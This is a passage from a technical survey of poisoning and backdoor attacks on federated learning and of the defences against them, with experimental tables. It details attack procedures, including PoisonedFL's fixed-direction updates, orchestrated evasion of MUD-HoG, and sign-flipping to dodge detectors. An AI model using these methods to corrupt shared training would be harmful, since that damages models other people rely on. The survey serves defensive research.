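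$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla f(x_{t-1})\rVert^2 \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\delta\right)} .$$

The left side is the average squared length of the gradient, which is zero where small changes to the model no longer reduce the loss. The right side goes to zero as training continues, so the attackers can't cause a permanent bias. But it shrinks slowly, and halving it takes four times as many rounds. For centred clipping, the proof allows at most 10% malicious clients and includes a constant of 4,000, so it is little guide to how many rounds a real system would need.

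In experiments on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, five or eleven of them malicious, momentum generally helped every aggregation rule, and centred clipping did best in almost all cases.

Both the theorem and the remedy assume IID data. An honest client with unusual data also differs from the others in the same direction every round. Momentum averages out its random variation but not this difference, so the client stands out more. Clipping would limit the client's influence without excluding it.

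### PoisonedFL: one direction throughout training

Many attacks push in inconsistent directions from round to round. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, measured what share of the entries in malicious updates changed sign between rounds on MNIST, with the trimmed mean as defence. In one earlier attack, about 10% changed sign per round during roughly the first 1,000 rounds, and the model's error was high. Later, more than 40% changed sign per round and the model recovered. This fits the idea that a steady push does harm and that honest updates repair the damage once the push becomes inconsistent.

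Their own attack, PoisonedFL, keeps its direction:

1. The attacker picks a random sign for every parameter and keeps these signs for the whole of training.
2. In each round, every malicious client sends an update with these signs. The attacker sets the relative sizes of its entries by estimating the honest ones from the last change in the shared model.
3. The update is $c$ times as long as that last change, where $c$ starts at 8.
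4. The attacker checks whether the model has moved in the chosen direction over the last 50 rounds. If the signs match no better than chance, the server has probably been rejecting the updates, so the attacker multiplies $c$ by 0.7, stopping at 0.5.

The attacker doesn't need to see honest updates or know the server's rule. The check is very sensitive. In a model with a million parameters, only 50.12% of the signs have to match to meet the check's 1% significance level, if the signs are independent. The chosen direction is random and not harmful in itself, but moving a trained network far enough along it ruins the network.

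Xie and colleagues tested the attack with 1,200 honest and 240 malicious clients. The server picked a tenth of all clients at random each round. The table shows the percentage of MNIST test digits that the final model got wrong. FLAME rejects suspicious updates, and FLDetector uses clients' histories to look for suspicious clients.

| Server's rule | No attack | A Little Is Enough | Min-Max | PoisonedFL |
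|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 2.1 | 2.3 | 97.9 | 90.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 2.1 | 2.3 | 6.2 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4.7 | 4.3 | 8.5 | 86.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.1 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 88.7 |
| FLAME | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 88.6 |
| FLDetector | 4.7 | 6.7 | 95.2 | 90.0 |

On CIFAR-10, PoisonedFL raised the error from 34–38% to at least 80% under all eight defences tested. It did the least damage on Purchase, where the error under FLAME rose from 12% to 28%.

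In these experiments, two objections to earlier attacks did not apply to PoisonedFL. Longer local training had weakened Min-Max, but PoisonedFL reduced the CIFAR-10 model to near-random guessing whether clients went through their data once or ten times per round. Choosing a small random share of clients each round didn't protect the model either.

The size of the push must matter as well as its fixed direction, because A Little Is Enough also shifts each parameter the same way in every round and did almost no harm here. PoisonedFL's pushes may not be small, since they start at eight times the length of the last combined update. That length could still be normal for a single client's update, because averaging more than 100 noisy updates makes the result much shorter than each of them.

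Xie and colleagues didn't test a median and standard-deviation filter. Multi-Krum and FLAME, which reject whole updates as such a filter does, were the hardest to defeat on CIFAR-10. Fake clients equal to 5% of the honest ones were enough to defeat all the other defences. Rejecting whole updates also forced the attacker to limit the length of the fake updates, whereas very large updates worked just as well against the median and the trimmed mean.

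A server that keeps records from earlier rounds could look for clients whose signs never change. Xie and colleagues built such a detector, and it easily found the original attack. When the attackers reversed about 8% of their signs at random in each round, the detector found none of the attackers, and the attack still succeeded.

### Orchestrated clients against a defence with memory

In *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026), Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy attacked MUD-HoG, a defence that keeps a history of each client's gradients. MUD-HoG comes from *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (2022) and tries to separate malicious clients from honest ones with poor data.

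In the attack, malicious clients first send their updates to a server run by the attacker, called the orchestrator. The orchestrator uses these updates to estimate the mean and standard deviation of honest values for each parameter. It then generates candidate updates that lie three to four standard deviations from the mean, against the direction of training, and tests each one on a copy of the real server's defence. A candidate scores higher when the defence misses malicious clients, and also when it flags honest ones.

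With 10% of clients malicious, accuracy under MUD-HoG fell from 91.4% to 67.5% on MNIST, from 83.9% to 68.5% on Fashion-MNIST and from 69.9% to 10% on CIFAR-10. When more than 30% of clients were malicious, the trimmed mean, Krum and MUD-HoG all failed. On MNIST, the attack did the most damage when it began in the first round, before MUD-HoG had any history to use.

The figures vary widely between set-ups. In another Fashion-MNIST experiment with 10% malicious clients, accuracy recovered to only 30–38%, even though the attack began later. Splitting the malicious clients among three orchestrators let accuracy recover to nearly 75%.

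This study is good evidence that memory alone doesn't protect a server from an attacker who knows the defence, but weak evidence that small pushes add up. Shifts of three to four standard deviations aren't small, and in one setting the attack began in round 10 and accuracy fell to 10% by round 11, far too quickly for slow accumulation.

### Predicting each client's next update

Instead of comparing clients with one another, a server can compare each client with its own past. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, a different group from the one behind FedDAB, predict client $i$'s next gradient from its previous one:

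$$\hat g_i^{\,t} = g_i^{\,t-1} + \hat H^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1}) .$$

Here $w_t$ is the shared model, and $\hat H^t$ is an estimate, based on earlier rounds, of how gradients change as the model changes. For example, in a model with one parameter, if a client's last gradient was 2, the parameter changed by −0.5 and $\hat H^t$ is 1, the predicted gradient is 1.5. A client's suspicion score is its average prediction error over the last $N$ rounds. If the scores form more than one cluster, the server splits the clients into two groups, removes the group with the higher average score and restarts training.

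Checking a client's updates against the server's predictions could protect honest clients with unusual data. The hospital with rare patients was 3.2 standard deviations from the median, but its updates followed a regular pattern, so the server might predict them well. However, FLDetector uses the same $\hat H^t$ for every client, so its predictions will be poor for a client whose gradients change differently from the rest.

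Zhang, Cao and colleagues report that FLDetector accurately detected malicious clients in several attacks, including the backdoor version of A Little Is Enough and attacks designed against FLDetector. However, *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that FLDetector often failed to detect them accurately, and attributed this to non-IID data. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) criticises detection methods more broadly for often mistaking honest clients for malicious ones.

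In experiments by Xie and colleagues, FLDetector had the same error as the coordinate-wise median on four datasets when there was no attack, so the server apparently used the median after removing suspected attackers. Under the Min-Max attack on MNIST, the error was 8.5% with the median alone but 95.2% with FLDetector added, most likely because the server removed honest clients and kept the attackers. PoisonedFL can cause the same mistake because its updates always point in one direction, which makes them easy to predict.

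Shaaban and colleagues use nearly the same prediction in their defence, but estimate $\hat H$ separately for each client. After detecting the attack, their server reconstructs the model from stored updates. With 15% or 35% of clients malicious, this restored MNIST accuracy to between 89% and 93%. A steady attack like PoisonedFL or a harder dataset would be a harder test. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) consider MNIST inherently robust and report that about 30% of the 50 papers they reviewed tested their defences only on that dataset.

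In *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues treat the clients' models as a time series. Their filter, FLANDERS, forecasts all the models together and flags the clients whose models differ most from the forecast. To check that honest clients are more predictable, they followed one honest and one malicious client for 50 rounds on MNIST and measured how much each client's model revealed about its model in the next round. The honest client was more predictable than the malicious one under all four attacks tested. The statistical evidence was weakest for A Little Is Enough, though still strong ($p \approx 0.00008$). One pair of clients is a small sample, and none of the four attacks was designed to be predictable.

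### Reputation and permanent blocking

AFA remembers only whether it accepted or rejected each update. A client's reputation is the mean of a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1, with which Muñoz-González and colleagues describe the server's uncertainty about the client's true rate $q$ of good updates. After $g$ accepted and $b$ rejected updates, it is Beta($3+g$, $3+b$). The server blocks the client when

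$$P(q \le 0.5) > 0.95 .$$

The paper also gives the threshold as 0.5 in one place, but a single rejection would then block a new client. The formula gives 94.5% after five rejections in a row and 96.7% after six, so with a threshold of 0.95, blocking should take six rounds instead of the five that Muñoz-González and colleagues report.

A client's reputation record contains only the filter's decisions, so it can't expose an attacker whom the filter misses. Ten accepted updates raise a client's reputation from 0.5 to 0.81, whether the client is honest or a careful attacker. If an honest client has unusual data and passes the filter only five times in ten, its reputation stays at 0.5, so the careful attacker gets 1.6 times that client's weight.

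Weighting clients by reputation can strengthen a steady push. Suppose that ten of 50 clients are malicious and always pass the filter, while each honest client is rejected in a tenth of rounds. Over time, the honest clients' reputations approach 0.9 and the attackers' approach 1. In a typical round, the server then keeps 36 honest clients with a combined weight of 32.4 and ten attackers with a combined weight of 10. The attackers' share of the total weight rises from 20% to 23.6%.

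Old decisions also count as much as new ones toward a client's reputation. A client with 100 accepted updates has a reputation of 0.97, and ten rejections in a row reduce it only to 0.89. After only ten accepted updates, blocking a client still takes 20 consecutive rejections. An attacker can therefore send a detectable update every other round and never be blocked, provided the updates in between are accepted.

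An honest client with unusual data, such as a hospital with rare patients, would be blocked after six rounds if the filter rejected it every time. The server then stops selecting it, so it can't regain its reputation, even if the accepted range later widens enough to include its updates. An honest client that has a 50% chance of failing each round's check will also be blocked eventually if training lasts long enough.

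Karimireddy and colleagues call permanent removal "a decision of high risk" when discussing another method with memory. *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* warns that excluding unreliable clients can lose classes that few other clients have. Muñoz-González and colleagues acknowledge that honest clients can be blocked and note that a stronger starting distribution makes this less likely. Beta(10, 10) would raise the minimum number of rejections before blocking from six to nine, which gives the hospital three more rounds.

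## Can better scores separate attacks from unusual honest data?

A careful attacker and a hospital with unusual patients can send updates that are equally far from the median. To tell them apart, a server needs a score that responds to attacks but not to unusual data. The score must also keep working once attackers know about it and can adjust their updates to get a normal value. Most of the scores described so far measure an update's length or direction. Several newer methods instead test how the client's model behaves.

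### Training a model in reverse

MASA trains each client's model in reverse on clean images and excludes models whose error grows unusually large. Xu and colleagues argue that this exposes a backdoor because the parameters responsible for the trigger do little on ordinary images. Reverse training therefore mainly changes the other parameters, so a backdoored model's ordinary performance should collapse faster than an honest model's. This intuition is unproven, but it held in a small demonstration on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with two malicious clients out of six.

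Unusual data affect this score too. A client with photos of only two classes produces a model that has partly forgotten the other eight, so its error follows a different course in reverse training. MASA reduces the problem by mixing each update with the average of all updates before the test:

$$\tilde\Delta_i = \phi\,\Delta_i + (1-\phi)\,\bar\Delta .$$

With $\phi = 0.7$, the default, any two clients' updates differ 70% as much as they did before mixing. This also shrinks the differences between malicious and honest updates, so mixing helps only if it evens out the honest models' behaviour more than it hides the backdoor. Mixing helped on non-IID CIFAR-10 data, where MASA accepted 12.5% of malicious updates without it and 6.8% with it, and kept about 98% of honest updates either way. With $\phi = 0.3$, MASA kept only 81% of honest updates.

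Xu and colleagues also tested MASA on CIFAR-100 with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 instead of the usual 0.5. Under each of three attacks, the final model classified about 50% of triggered images correctly, compared with 56% of ordinary ones. With the best competing defences, models classified between 13% and 28% of triggered images correctly.

The number of clean, labelled images the server needs depends on how much the clients' data differ. The next table shows how often the BadNet backdoor succeeded on CIFAR-10 as Xu and colleagues reduced the number of images.

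| Clean images on the server | IID data | Non-IID data |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| 200 | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| 125 | 0.8% | 6.8% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 60.4% |
| 50 | 1.2% | 100% |

Fifty images were enough when clients had similar data, but 100 were too few when they didn't. Images from a generative model worked about as well as real ones, with an attack success rate of 1.5% on non-IID data. Generated images are an option only if someone already has a model that can produce the right kind, which is less likely for a rare disease than for the cars and frogs in CIFAR-10.

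### The same test with ten images

Kim, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning*, reduced the requirement to ten images. Their method, SURA, works as follows:

1. The server mixes each update with the average, as in MASA, but with a weight of 0.9 on the client's own update.
2. It measures the resulting model's error on the ten images.
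3. It trains the model in reverse on these images 12 times.
4. It measures the error again. The client's score is the increase.
5. It excludes every client whose score is more than 2.03 scaled MADs above the median.

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals using running averages of earlier signals. Reverse training changes these averages as well as the parameters, and by different amounts for different clients. Before the second measurement, the server in SURA restores the shared model's averages so that the score reflects only the changed parameters.

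Both changes to MASA's measurement lowered the backdoor success rate. With 12 repetitions, adding up the error along the way, as MASA does, left an average rate of 81.7%. Measuring the error only at the end reduced it to 29.0%, and restoring the running averages reduced it to 0.8%.

Kim and colleagues ran the training without attackers and set the threshold at the value that 2% of honest scores exceeded. A normal distribution would give a similar share, with about 2.1% of values more than 2.03 standard deviations above the centre. Unlike tuning on rounds full of attackers, this method keeps the threshold from being too strict when nobody attacks, but it requires training runs known to be clean.

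The main experiment used CIFAR-100 with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 and four malicious clients out of 20. The success rates are averages over six attacks, including A Little Is Enough.

| Method | Clean images on the server | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0 | 99.3% |
| AlignIns | 0 | 11.5% |
| MASA | 10 | 80.1% |
| SURA | 10 | 0.5% |
| MASA | 500 | 0.4% |
| Perfect filter | – | 0.3% |

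SURA rejected 95.2% of malicious updates and 1.65% of honest ones. Over 100 rounds, this means it accepted about 19 of 400 malicious updates and rejected about 26 of 1,600 honest ones. Kim and colleagues don't report whether the same few clients sent those 26. The choice of images made little difference. Average attack success stayed at or below 1% with four different sets of ten images, although ten images can cover at most a tenth of the dataset's classes.

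BadNet's success rate against AlignIns averaged 33.7%, with a standard deviation of 46.8 points. These figures would result if AlignIns failed completely in one of three runs and blocked the attack in the other two.

SURA did much worse on CIFAR-10 with a different network and unchanged settings, where backdoors succeeded 26.1% of the time on average. A threshold from one task may therefore not suit another, and recalibrating requires clean training runs for each new task. In the same test, backdoors succeeded 48.7% of the time against MASA with 500 images, whereas Xu and colleagues had reported less than 1% for BadNet on similar data. The two figures cover different sets of attacks, and Kim and colleagues may not have tuned MASA as carefully as their own method. Still, defences often do worse when retested. *BackFed* (2025) ran 10 attacks and 21 defences under the same conditions and found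 that several popular defences did worse than their original papers had reported.

Kim and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how SURA works and adjusted their updates to pass. These attackers succeeded at most 0.4% of the time without the server's ten images, but 94.9% of the time when they had the images and could adjust both the direction and length of their updates. The server uses the same ten images in every round, so SURA's protection depends on keeping them secret for the whole of training.

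MASA's larger image set may be harder to protect in this sense. Scores from 500 images depend less on which images the server chose, so an attacker could probably use similar images of their own to predict them more accurately.

### Testing models on other clients' data

A server without clean data can ask clients to test one another's models. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) tested nine defences against the distributed backdoor attack, including two of this kind, CrowdGuard and FLShield. The server picked 25 of 100 clients per round, and 30% of participants were malicious. Ye and colleagues counted a defence as successful if it kept the backdoor's success rate below 20% and reduced accuracy by no more than three percentage points.

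On CIFAR-10, CrowdGuard failed whenever clients had different mixes of classes. FLShield withstood moderate differences but failed under severe ones, with backdoor success above 93%. If an honest client has mostly photos of cats, its model will label many of another client's photos "cat", much as a malicious model favours the attacker's chosen label. Testing behaviour therefore has the same weakness as testing distance, because unusual honest data also change a model's behaviour.

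Ye and colleagues then made the honest clients' data as different as possible by giving each client images of a single class. The attackers held rare images with false labels, an approach that *Attack of the Tails* (2020) introduced as "edge-case backdoors". Every client trained the model to give one label to a kind of image that few others had. No client could check whether another's labels were right, and eight of the nine defences failed. FLDetector's predictions and FLShield's tests even favoured the attackers, because the shared model learned more from their consistent updates than from the conflicting honest ones.

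The exception was FoolsGold, which looks for clients whose updates are suspiciously alike. It worked because the attackers all used the same kind of images, but Ye and colleagues point out that attackers could evade FoolsGold by making their updates differ.

They conclude that every defence of this type must fail once clients' data differ enough. Their evidence is this extreme case and tests on three of the better defences, not a general proof. FLAME, which groups updates by direction, protected CIFAR-10 down to a Dirichlet parameter of 0.4 but not below it. The theorems on differences between clients set a related limit, but on overall error rather than backdoors.

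The results for MASA and SURA at a parameter of 0.1 seem to contradict this pessimism, but both come from CIFAR-100. If the parameter multiplies a vector of ones, a client at 0.1 effectively has data from about ten classes in CIFAR-100 but fewer than two in CIFAR-10. Both methods also use clean labels, which give the server information that the clients' updates don't contain. Neither paper tests the single-class case. Clean labels would expose an edge-case backdoor only if the server's images included the rare inputs the attacker had chosen.

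*Attack of the Tails* also argues on theoretical grounds that no efficient procedure is likely to detect backdoors in general. This result concerns the hardest cases, so a detector can still work well on ordinary networks. However, a detector that catches six known attacks may miss a seventh.

### Combining many scores

Another approach is to measure so many properties that an attacker can't keep them all normal. In *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026) take 22 measurements of each update, such as its length, its agreement with the average and the share of its change that is in the last layer. Their method, FedMAST, combines these into three main scores and normally excludes a client if at least two of its scores are more than three scaled MADs above the median. A further score adds up small changes in the structure of a client's updates over many rounds.

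The scores caught different attacks. One attack, which keeps every layer's update in line with the honest direction, almost never triggered the main scores, but the long-term score flagged 89% of its updates. Without the long-term score, this attack's success rate rose from 1.2% to 24.1%. Another attack always triggered the main scores but never the long-term score.

Subramanian and colleagues also designed an attack against FedMAST itself, in which the attackers knew the method but couldn't see the current honest updates or the server's records. FedMAST rejected all their updates, and the backdoor succeeded less than 1% of the time, compared with 98.7% under AlignIns and 26.2% under FLAME. However, FedMAST started with records from 50 rounds without attackers. The model also reached about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is higher than a network with only 270,000 parameters normally reaches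 even when trained on all the data in one place, so the test may have been unusually easy.

Subramanian and colleagues report which honest clients the filter rejected. Over six experiments, it rejected 13.5% of honest updates. The rate was 69.2% for the five worst-affected clients, which implies a rate of about 10% for the other clients. In further tests with larger differences between clients, the filter rejected between 82% and 93% of updates from the five worst-affected clients.

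An average exclusion rate can hide repeated exclusions of the same clients. In one experiment, the filter rejected 83% of five clients' updates, even though their mixes of classes were about as varied as everyone else's. So a client can be excluded without having rare classes, and checking the class mix wouldn't have identified these clients in advance. Overall accuracy fell by only half a percentage point, but the paper doesn't report the model's accuracy on the excluded clients' own data.

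*BART-FL* (Mia and Amini, 2025), which is meant for federations of organisations, combines several comparisons differently. According to *Hammer and Anvil*, the server compresses the updates to a few dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which they vary most. It then measures how similar each pair is and splits the clients into two groups. A vote among three statistics, one of them based on the MAD, decides which group to keep. If the server always makes this split, it will exclude some honest clients even when nobody attacks, and a client with unusual data could easily be one of them.

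### A theory of the gap

In *Hammer and Anvil*, first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues argue that no filter can be enough by itself, however good its score. They describe a backdoor attack by how far the malicious updates deviate from the honest ones:

$$\delta = \bigl\lVert \mathbb{E}[\bar\Delta_{\text{honest}}] - \mathbb{E}[\bar\Delta_{\text{malicious}}] \bigr\rVert ,$$

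where the bars mark averages over the honest and the malicious clients. They then divide defences into two types. The "anvil" consists of outlier filters and robust aggregation, which work best when $\delta$ is large. The "hammer" consists of methods that repair the shared model after aggregation, for example by training it further on clean data. These work best when $\delta$ is small, because a weak backdoor disappears after a little training and a strong one survives unless the server changes the model so much that it loses accuracy.

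Suppose a filter stops every attack with $\delta$ above $\delta_1$, and fine-tuning removes every backdoor with $\delta$ below $\delta_2$. If $\delta_2 < \delta_1$, an attacker can try to evade both defences by choosing a $\delta$ between the two thresholds. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pairs of defences have $\delta_2 \ge \delta_1$, which would leave no gap to exploit.

They present the main steps as propositions and corollaries but support them with informal reasoning about outliers and training rather than full proofs. Only experiments support the conjecture.

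At least one of the corollaries is false as written. It states that every defence of the first type has some $\delta_1$ above which it removes any backdoor. A median and standard-deviation filter with a multiplier of 3 is a counterexample, because masking can hide four colluding clients out of 20 however far their updates are from the others. The paper's own experiments include another counterexample, in which two clients with very long updates defeated the median of means, a rule that averages the updates in random groups and takes the median of those averages.

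A single distance also does not capture the direction of an update. Two attacks with the same $\delta$ can differ greatly in how well they plant a backdoor and how easily fine-tuning removes it. The theory is therefore better understood as a reason to combine different kinds of defence than as a guarantee.

### An attacker who sees everything

Fenaux and colleagues tested the argument with an attacker who knows the server's rule and settings and sees every honest update before sending any malicious ones. This attacker can look for the most harmful update that a filter will still accept. The experiments used the CIFAR-10 dataset and 20 clients, up to eight of them malicious.

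One malicious client was enough to defeat Krum, with a backdoor success rate of 97.3%. Two malicious clients narrowly defeated FLAME, with a success rate of 55.6%. Multi-Metrics, which combines three measures of distance between clients and keeps the 30% of clients with the best scores, failed only when there were four malicious clients, with a success rate of 98.9%. Fine-tuning alone failed against one malicious client.

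Like some other methods, Multi-Metrics weights each accepted update by the amount of data the client reports, which the server can't verify. A malicious client that passes the filter can therefore claim an enormous dataset and dominate the average.

Fenaux and colleagues designed attacks on 13 defences but ran only seven, leaving out those on MASA, BART-FL and AlignIns, among others. They expect these attacks to work because the defences rely on principles similar to those of Krum and Multi-Metrics. That is plausible for BART-FL and AlignIns, which also compare updates directly, but less so for MASA, whose score depends on images that the attacker may not have. Their planned attack on MASA would use the attacker's own images instead. It may fail, since attackers without the server's exact images failed in tests of SURA. But the server had only ten images in those tests, and MASA's 500 may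 be easier to imitate. MASA's resistance to an attacker with full knowledge is therefore still unknown.

### Filtering followed by fine-tuning

To close the gap, Fenaux and colleagues added fine-tuning to each filter or aggregation rule. The server trains the aggregated model on 2,000 clean images with a learning rate that starts high, and limits the size of each step to keep training stable. The table shows the smallest number of malicious clients that defeated each rule with and without fine-tuning. The last two columns give results for that number with fine-tuning, or for eight malicious clients if no attack succeeded.

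| Rule | Needed without fine-tuning | Needed with fine-tuning | Backdoor success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | more than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | more than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | more than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Limit on length | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |

The first three combinations also held up on MNIST and on non-IID CIFAR-10 data with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. This clearly improves on using Krum or fine-tuning alone, since a single client could defeat either one.

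Fenaux and colleagues call these three combinations "undefeated", but they appear to count a defence as broken only when the backdoor works more than half the time. A trigger that works on 35.5% of images is still a serious problem if the attacker can try several times. The combinations also lowered accuracy by between five and ten percentage points, from 84.6% with no defence and eight attackers. On non-IID data, their accuracy was only 70% to 74%.

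The attacks may not have been the strongest possible either. Fenaux and colleagues argue that the best attack on a filter is also the best attack on that filter followed by fine-tuning, so they didn't need to design new ones. This follows only if $\delta$ alone determines whether a backdoor survives. An attacker who expected the fine-tuning could instead look for a backdoor that clean training hardly affects, even if that meant a smaller deviation.

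The attack that defeated Krum with one client assumes that the attacker sees every honest update in time. Few real attackers could, so the result is weak evidence of how often such attacks would succeed in practice. The same assumption makes the combined defences' results more impressive, because a weaker attacker should do no better. But the attacker in those tests isn't stated to know the server's clean data, and an attacker who knew such data defeated SURA.

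The server needs clean data equal to about 1% to 4% of all the training data. The 2,000 images are 4% of CIFAR-10's training set, slightly fewer than the 2,400 that an average client held. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the data could come from one trusted client, a public source or volunteers. A group of hospitals might trust one member to supply the data. With phones, the server would probably have to rely on volunteers.

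However, if the trusted hospital has never treated the rare disease, its clean records contain examples of neither the disease nor any backdoor, so fine-tuning on them could weaken what the model has learned about both. A representative sample would help, but if 1% of patients have the disease, 2,000 records would include only about 20 cases.

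## How many clients attackers control and what the server can see

In most of the experiments described so far, attackers controlled between 10% and 50% of the clients. How realistic that is depends on who the clients are. Filtering also depends on the server seeing individual updates, which some systems hide.

### Millions of phones or a few organisations

Cross-device training runs on phones or similar devices. It may involve thousands or billions of clients, and the server picks a small fraction of them in each round. Cross-silo training involves a small number of organisations, such as hospitals or banks, which all take part in every round.

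Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that attack research fits neither setting. Earlier studies of untargeted attacks typically simulated 50 to 100 clients that all took part in every round, as organisations would. But they let the attacker write the updates of 20% to 50% of the clients, which would mean hacking a large share of the hospitals or banks in a group.

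Shejwalkar and colleagues consider much smaller shares realistic for phones. An attacker who only tampers with the data on phones might compromise 0.1% of clients. An attacker who writes updates directly has to break into each phone's operating system, and might compromise 0.01%. These figures come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from observed attacks. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which runs one of the largest federated learning systems, so they knew production systems well but also had an interest in finding them safe.

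Their main argument is that controlling many clients would be expensive. Google's Gboard keyboard had about a billion installations, so controlling a quarter of its clients would mean controlling 250 million phones. A phone bought for hacking costs about $25, so 0.01% of Gboard's clients would cost $2.5 million and a quarter would cost more than $6 billion. Attackers could instead build or rent a network of infected phones, but they would have to evade security software and keep their code working as the app changed, and they could make money more directly by stealing passwords from the same phones. An insider at the app's maker might reach a much larger share of clients, but could probably control the server too, in which case no filter would help.

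Shejwalkar and colleagues also consider direct tampering by organisations impractical. Hospitals and banks sign contracts and employ professionals to maintain their software, and anyone who hacked them would risk prosecution.

### What a very small share of attackers can do

To test these shares, Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated between 1,000 and 34,000 clients and had the server pick 25 or 50 per round. The table shows their reported accuracy with plain averaging.

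| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% of clients with tampered data | 0.01% of clients sending harmful updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

They conclude that plain averaging is "highly robust" at realistic shares. The FEMNIST figures are uncertain, because another passage of the paper gives a loss of about five points instead of two for tampered data, and two instead of ten for harmful updates.

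A bigger problem is that the reported accuracy is the highest the model reached in any round. The attackers multiplied harmful updates by a huge number, such as $10^{20}$, so a single one ruins a plain average. On FEMNIST, the server made 25,000 selections over 500 rounds, so with 0.01% of clients malicious it would pick an attacker 2.5 times on average, with about an 8% chance of never picking one. In most runs, the reported accuracy therefore probably comes from a model from before the first attack. A server that detected the damage could go back to that model, but one that kept the final model would often end up with a useless one.

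Larger rounds are more likely to include an attacker. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, at least one attacker would be present in 39% of rounds with 5,000 clients, compared with 0.5% of rounds with 50.

The evidence for simple defences is much stronger. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested a limit on each update's length, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. At the realistic shares of malicious clients, none of the three lost more than about one percentage point of accuracy. Even when 0.1% of clients sent harmful updates for 5,000 rounds, accuracy fell by less than five points with the length limit and not at all with the other two. The length limit also needs the least computation, since the server checks each update separately. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, real applications used only plain averaging in 2021.

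They didn't test a median and standard-deviation filter, but with so few attackers it should catch crude updates easily. Masking would hardly matter, because a lone outlier among 50 clients can be seven standard deviations from the median. But nearly all the clients it excluded would be honest. If honest scores were normally distributed, the filter excluded clients more than two standard deviations from the median in either direction, and 0.01% of clients were malicious, it would exclude about 450 honest clients for each attacker, even if it caught all the attackers. A length limit would also shorten some honest updates, but wouldn't discard them.

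### Small groups, fake clients and backdoors

These shares don't apply to small groups of organisations. One dishonest or faulty member among ten hospitals is 10% of the clients, and it takes part in every round. Contracts make deliberate sabotage less likely but don't prevent wrong labels or broken software.

Shejwalkar and colleagues found that tampered data did no harm in a simulation of 50 organisations, even with plain averaging. But they assumed that each organisation collects data from many people and that only a small percentage of them are malicious. In the water treatment experiments described earlier, three of ten sites trained on falsified readings, and the detector missed noticeably more of the chosen cyberattacks. These results can both be right, because a few malicious people who supply data to an organisation have much less influence than a malicious organisation.

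Very small groups also limit what a median and standard-deviation filter can do. With five clients, no score, however extreme, can be more than about 2.6 standard deviations from the median, so a filter with a multiplier of 3 would never exclude a client.

Another objection is that attackers may not need to hack real phones, because they can run fake clients in software. In the PoisonedFL experiments, Xie and colleagues added fake clients equal to 20% of the number of genuine ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems keep such clients out, and argue that a company facing millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before using federated learning. This is sensible advice, but their conclusion then depends on how well the server checks that each client is a real device.

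*Back to the Drawing Board* also covers only untargeted attacks, and a backdoor may need far fewer clients. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) studied a single malicious client that makes the model misclassify chosen inputs. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, this attack always changed the label of a single input under plain averaging. Bhagoji and colleagues found that it also worked against Krum and the coordinate-wise median. Mislabelling the client's data was not effective, so the attacker had to write the update directly.

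The server would still almost never select a single attacker among a billion phones. The result matters most for small groups, where the attacker takes part in every round, and for attackers who control thousands of phones.

### Seventeen defences under the same conditions

Researchers usually choose the attacks and settings they use to test a new defence. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead ran 15 attacks against 17 defences and plain averaging under common conditions. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, IID and non-IID data (the latter from a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 0.5), and clients that trained for either one step or several steps per round.

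None of the 17 defences is a plain median and standard-deviation filter. The closest is SignGuard, which first removes updates whose length falls outside fixed multiples of the median length, regardless of the spread. It then groups the remaining clients by the signs in their updates and keeps the largest group. DnC, from Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's earlier paper on Min-Max, finds the direction in which updates vary most and removes the clients furthest along it. In FLTrust, which isn't an outlier filter in this sense, the server trains on its own clean data, gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction to its own, and rescales all updates to the length of its own.

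The table shows results for CIFAR-10. The first three columns give accuracy averaged over eight untargeted attacks. The last column gives the success rate averaged over seven targeted attacks, mostly backdoors, and over all four combinations of data and training.

| Rule | IID, one step | Non-IID, one step | Non-IID, several steps | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 57.4% | 51.1% | 56.8% | 57.9% |
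| SignGuard | 71.8% | 44.5% | 72.8% | 37.3% |
| DnC | 75.2% | 52.3% | 75.4% | 17.6% |
| FLAME | 74.6% | 51.7% | 68.0% | 17.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 67.1% | 46.0% | 71.5% | 8.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 71.4% | 61.0% | 71.0% | 54.5% |
| Limit on length | 65.8% | 63.5% | 67.6% | 54.5% |
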